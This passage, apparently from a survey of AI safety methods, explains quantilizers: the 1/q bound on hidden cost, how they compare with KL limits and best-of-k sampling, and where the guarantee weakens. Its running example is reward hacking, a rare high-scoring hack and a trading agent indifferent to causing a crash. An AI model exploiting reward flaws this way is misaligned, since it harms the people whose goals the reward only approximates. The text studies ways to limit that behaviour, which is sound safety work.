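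### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed a limit that does not depend on how large a reward is. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of this work, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market, without regard for whether it causes a crash. *When to use quantilization* (Carey, 2019) defines Taylor's alternative to such an agent, a q-quantilizer, as an agent that ranks the actions in some base distribution by expected reward and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

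With q = 0.01, the agent chooses from the best 1 percent of what the reference would do. No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as before, because the agent only removes the other 99 percent and scales up the rest. If c(a) ≥ 0 is the hidden cost of action a, then

Σ π_q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ π_ref(a) c(a),

so the average hidden cost is at most 100 times that of the reference. The one-in-a-million hack appears at most once in 10,000 answers, whether its score is 2 or two trillion.

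A KL limit can allow much more hacking than a quantilizer with the same divergence from the reference policy. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a divergence of log 100, or 4.6. Another policy at that distance could use the one-in-a-million hack in 38 percent of its answers, because a KL limit restricts only the total change in the policy, while a quantilizer limits how much more likely each action can become.

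Best-of-k sampling has a similar bound. An answer has to appear among the k samples before the model can return it, so its probability rises by at most a factor of k. Best-of-100 therefore also limits the hack to at most one answer in 10,000.

The bound is useful only if the reference seldom does serious harm. Carey gives a reason to expect this when the reference comes from human demonstrations. People may forget some failures when they write a reward, but they are unlikely to leave out mistakes they often make. Rare but very large harms can still dominate the average. If one action in a million does a million units of damage, the reference causes one unit on average and the quantilizer may cause 100.

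Long tasks also weaken the guarantee. An agent that quantilizes each of ten decisions separately, with q = 0.1, can make a particular sequence of actions 10¹⁰ times as likely as it is under the reference. Quantilizing over whole plans brings the limit back to a factor of 10, but the agent must then find good plans among those the reference would produce, and for a difficult task there may be very few.

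Making q too small can also remove the benefit. Kwa and colleagues studied an agent that, like a quantilizer, picks at random among answers whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. A smaller q means a higher threshold. If the proxy's errors are independent of the true value and have a much heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually selects answers almost entirely for their errors, and their average true value falls back to that of the reference. Meanwhile, the limit on hidden harm keeps growing as 1/q.
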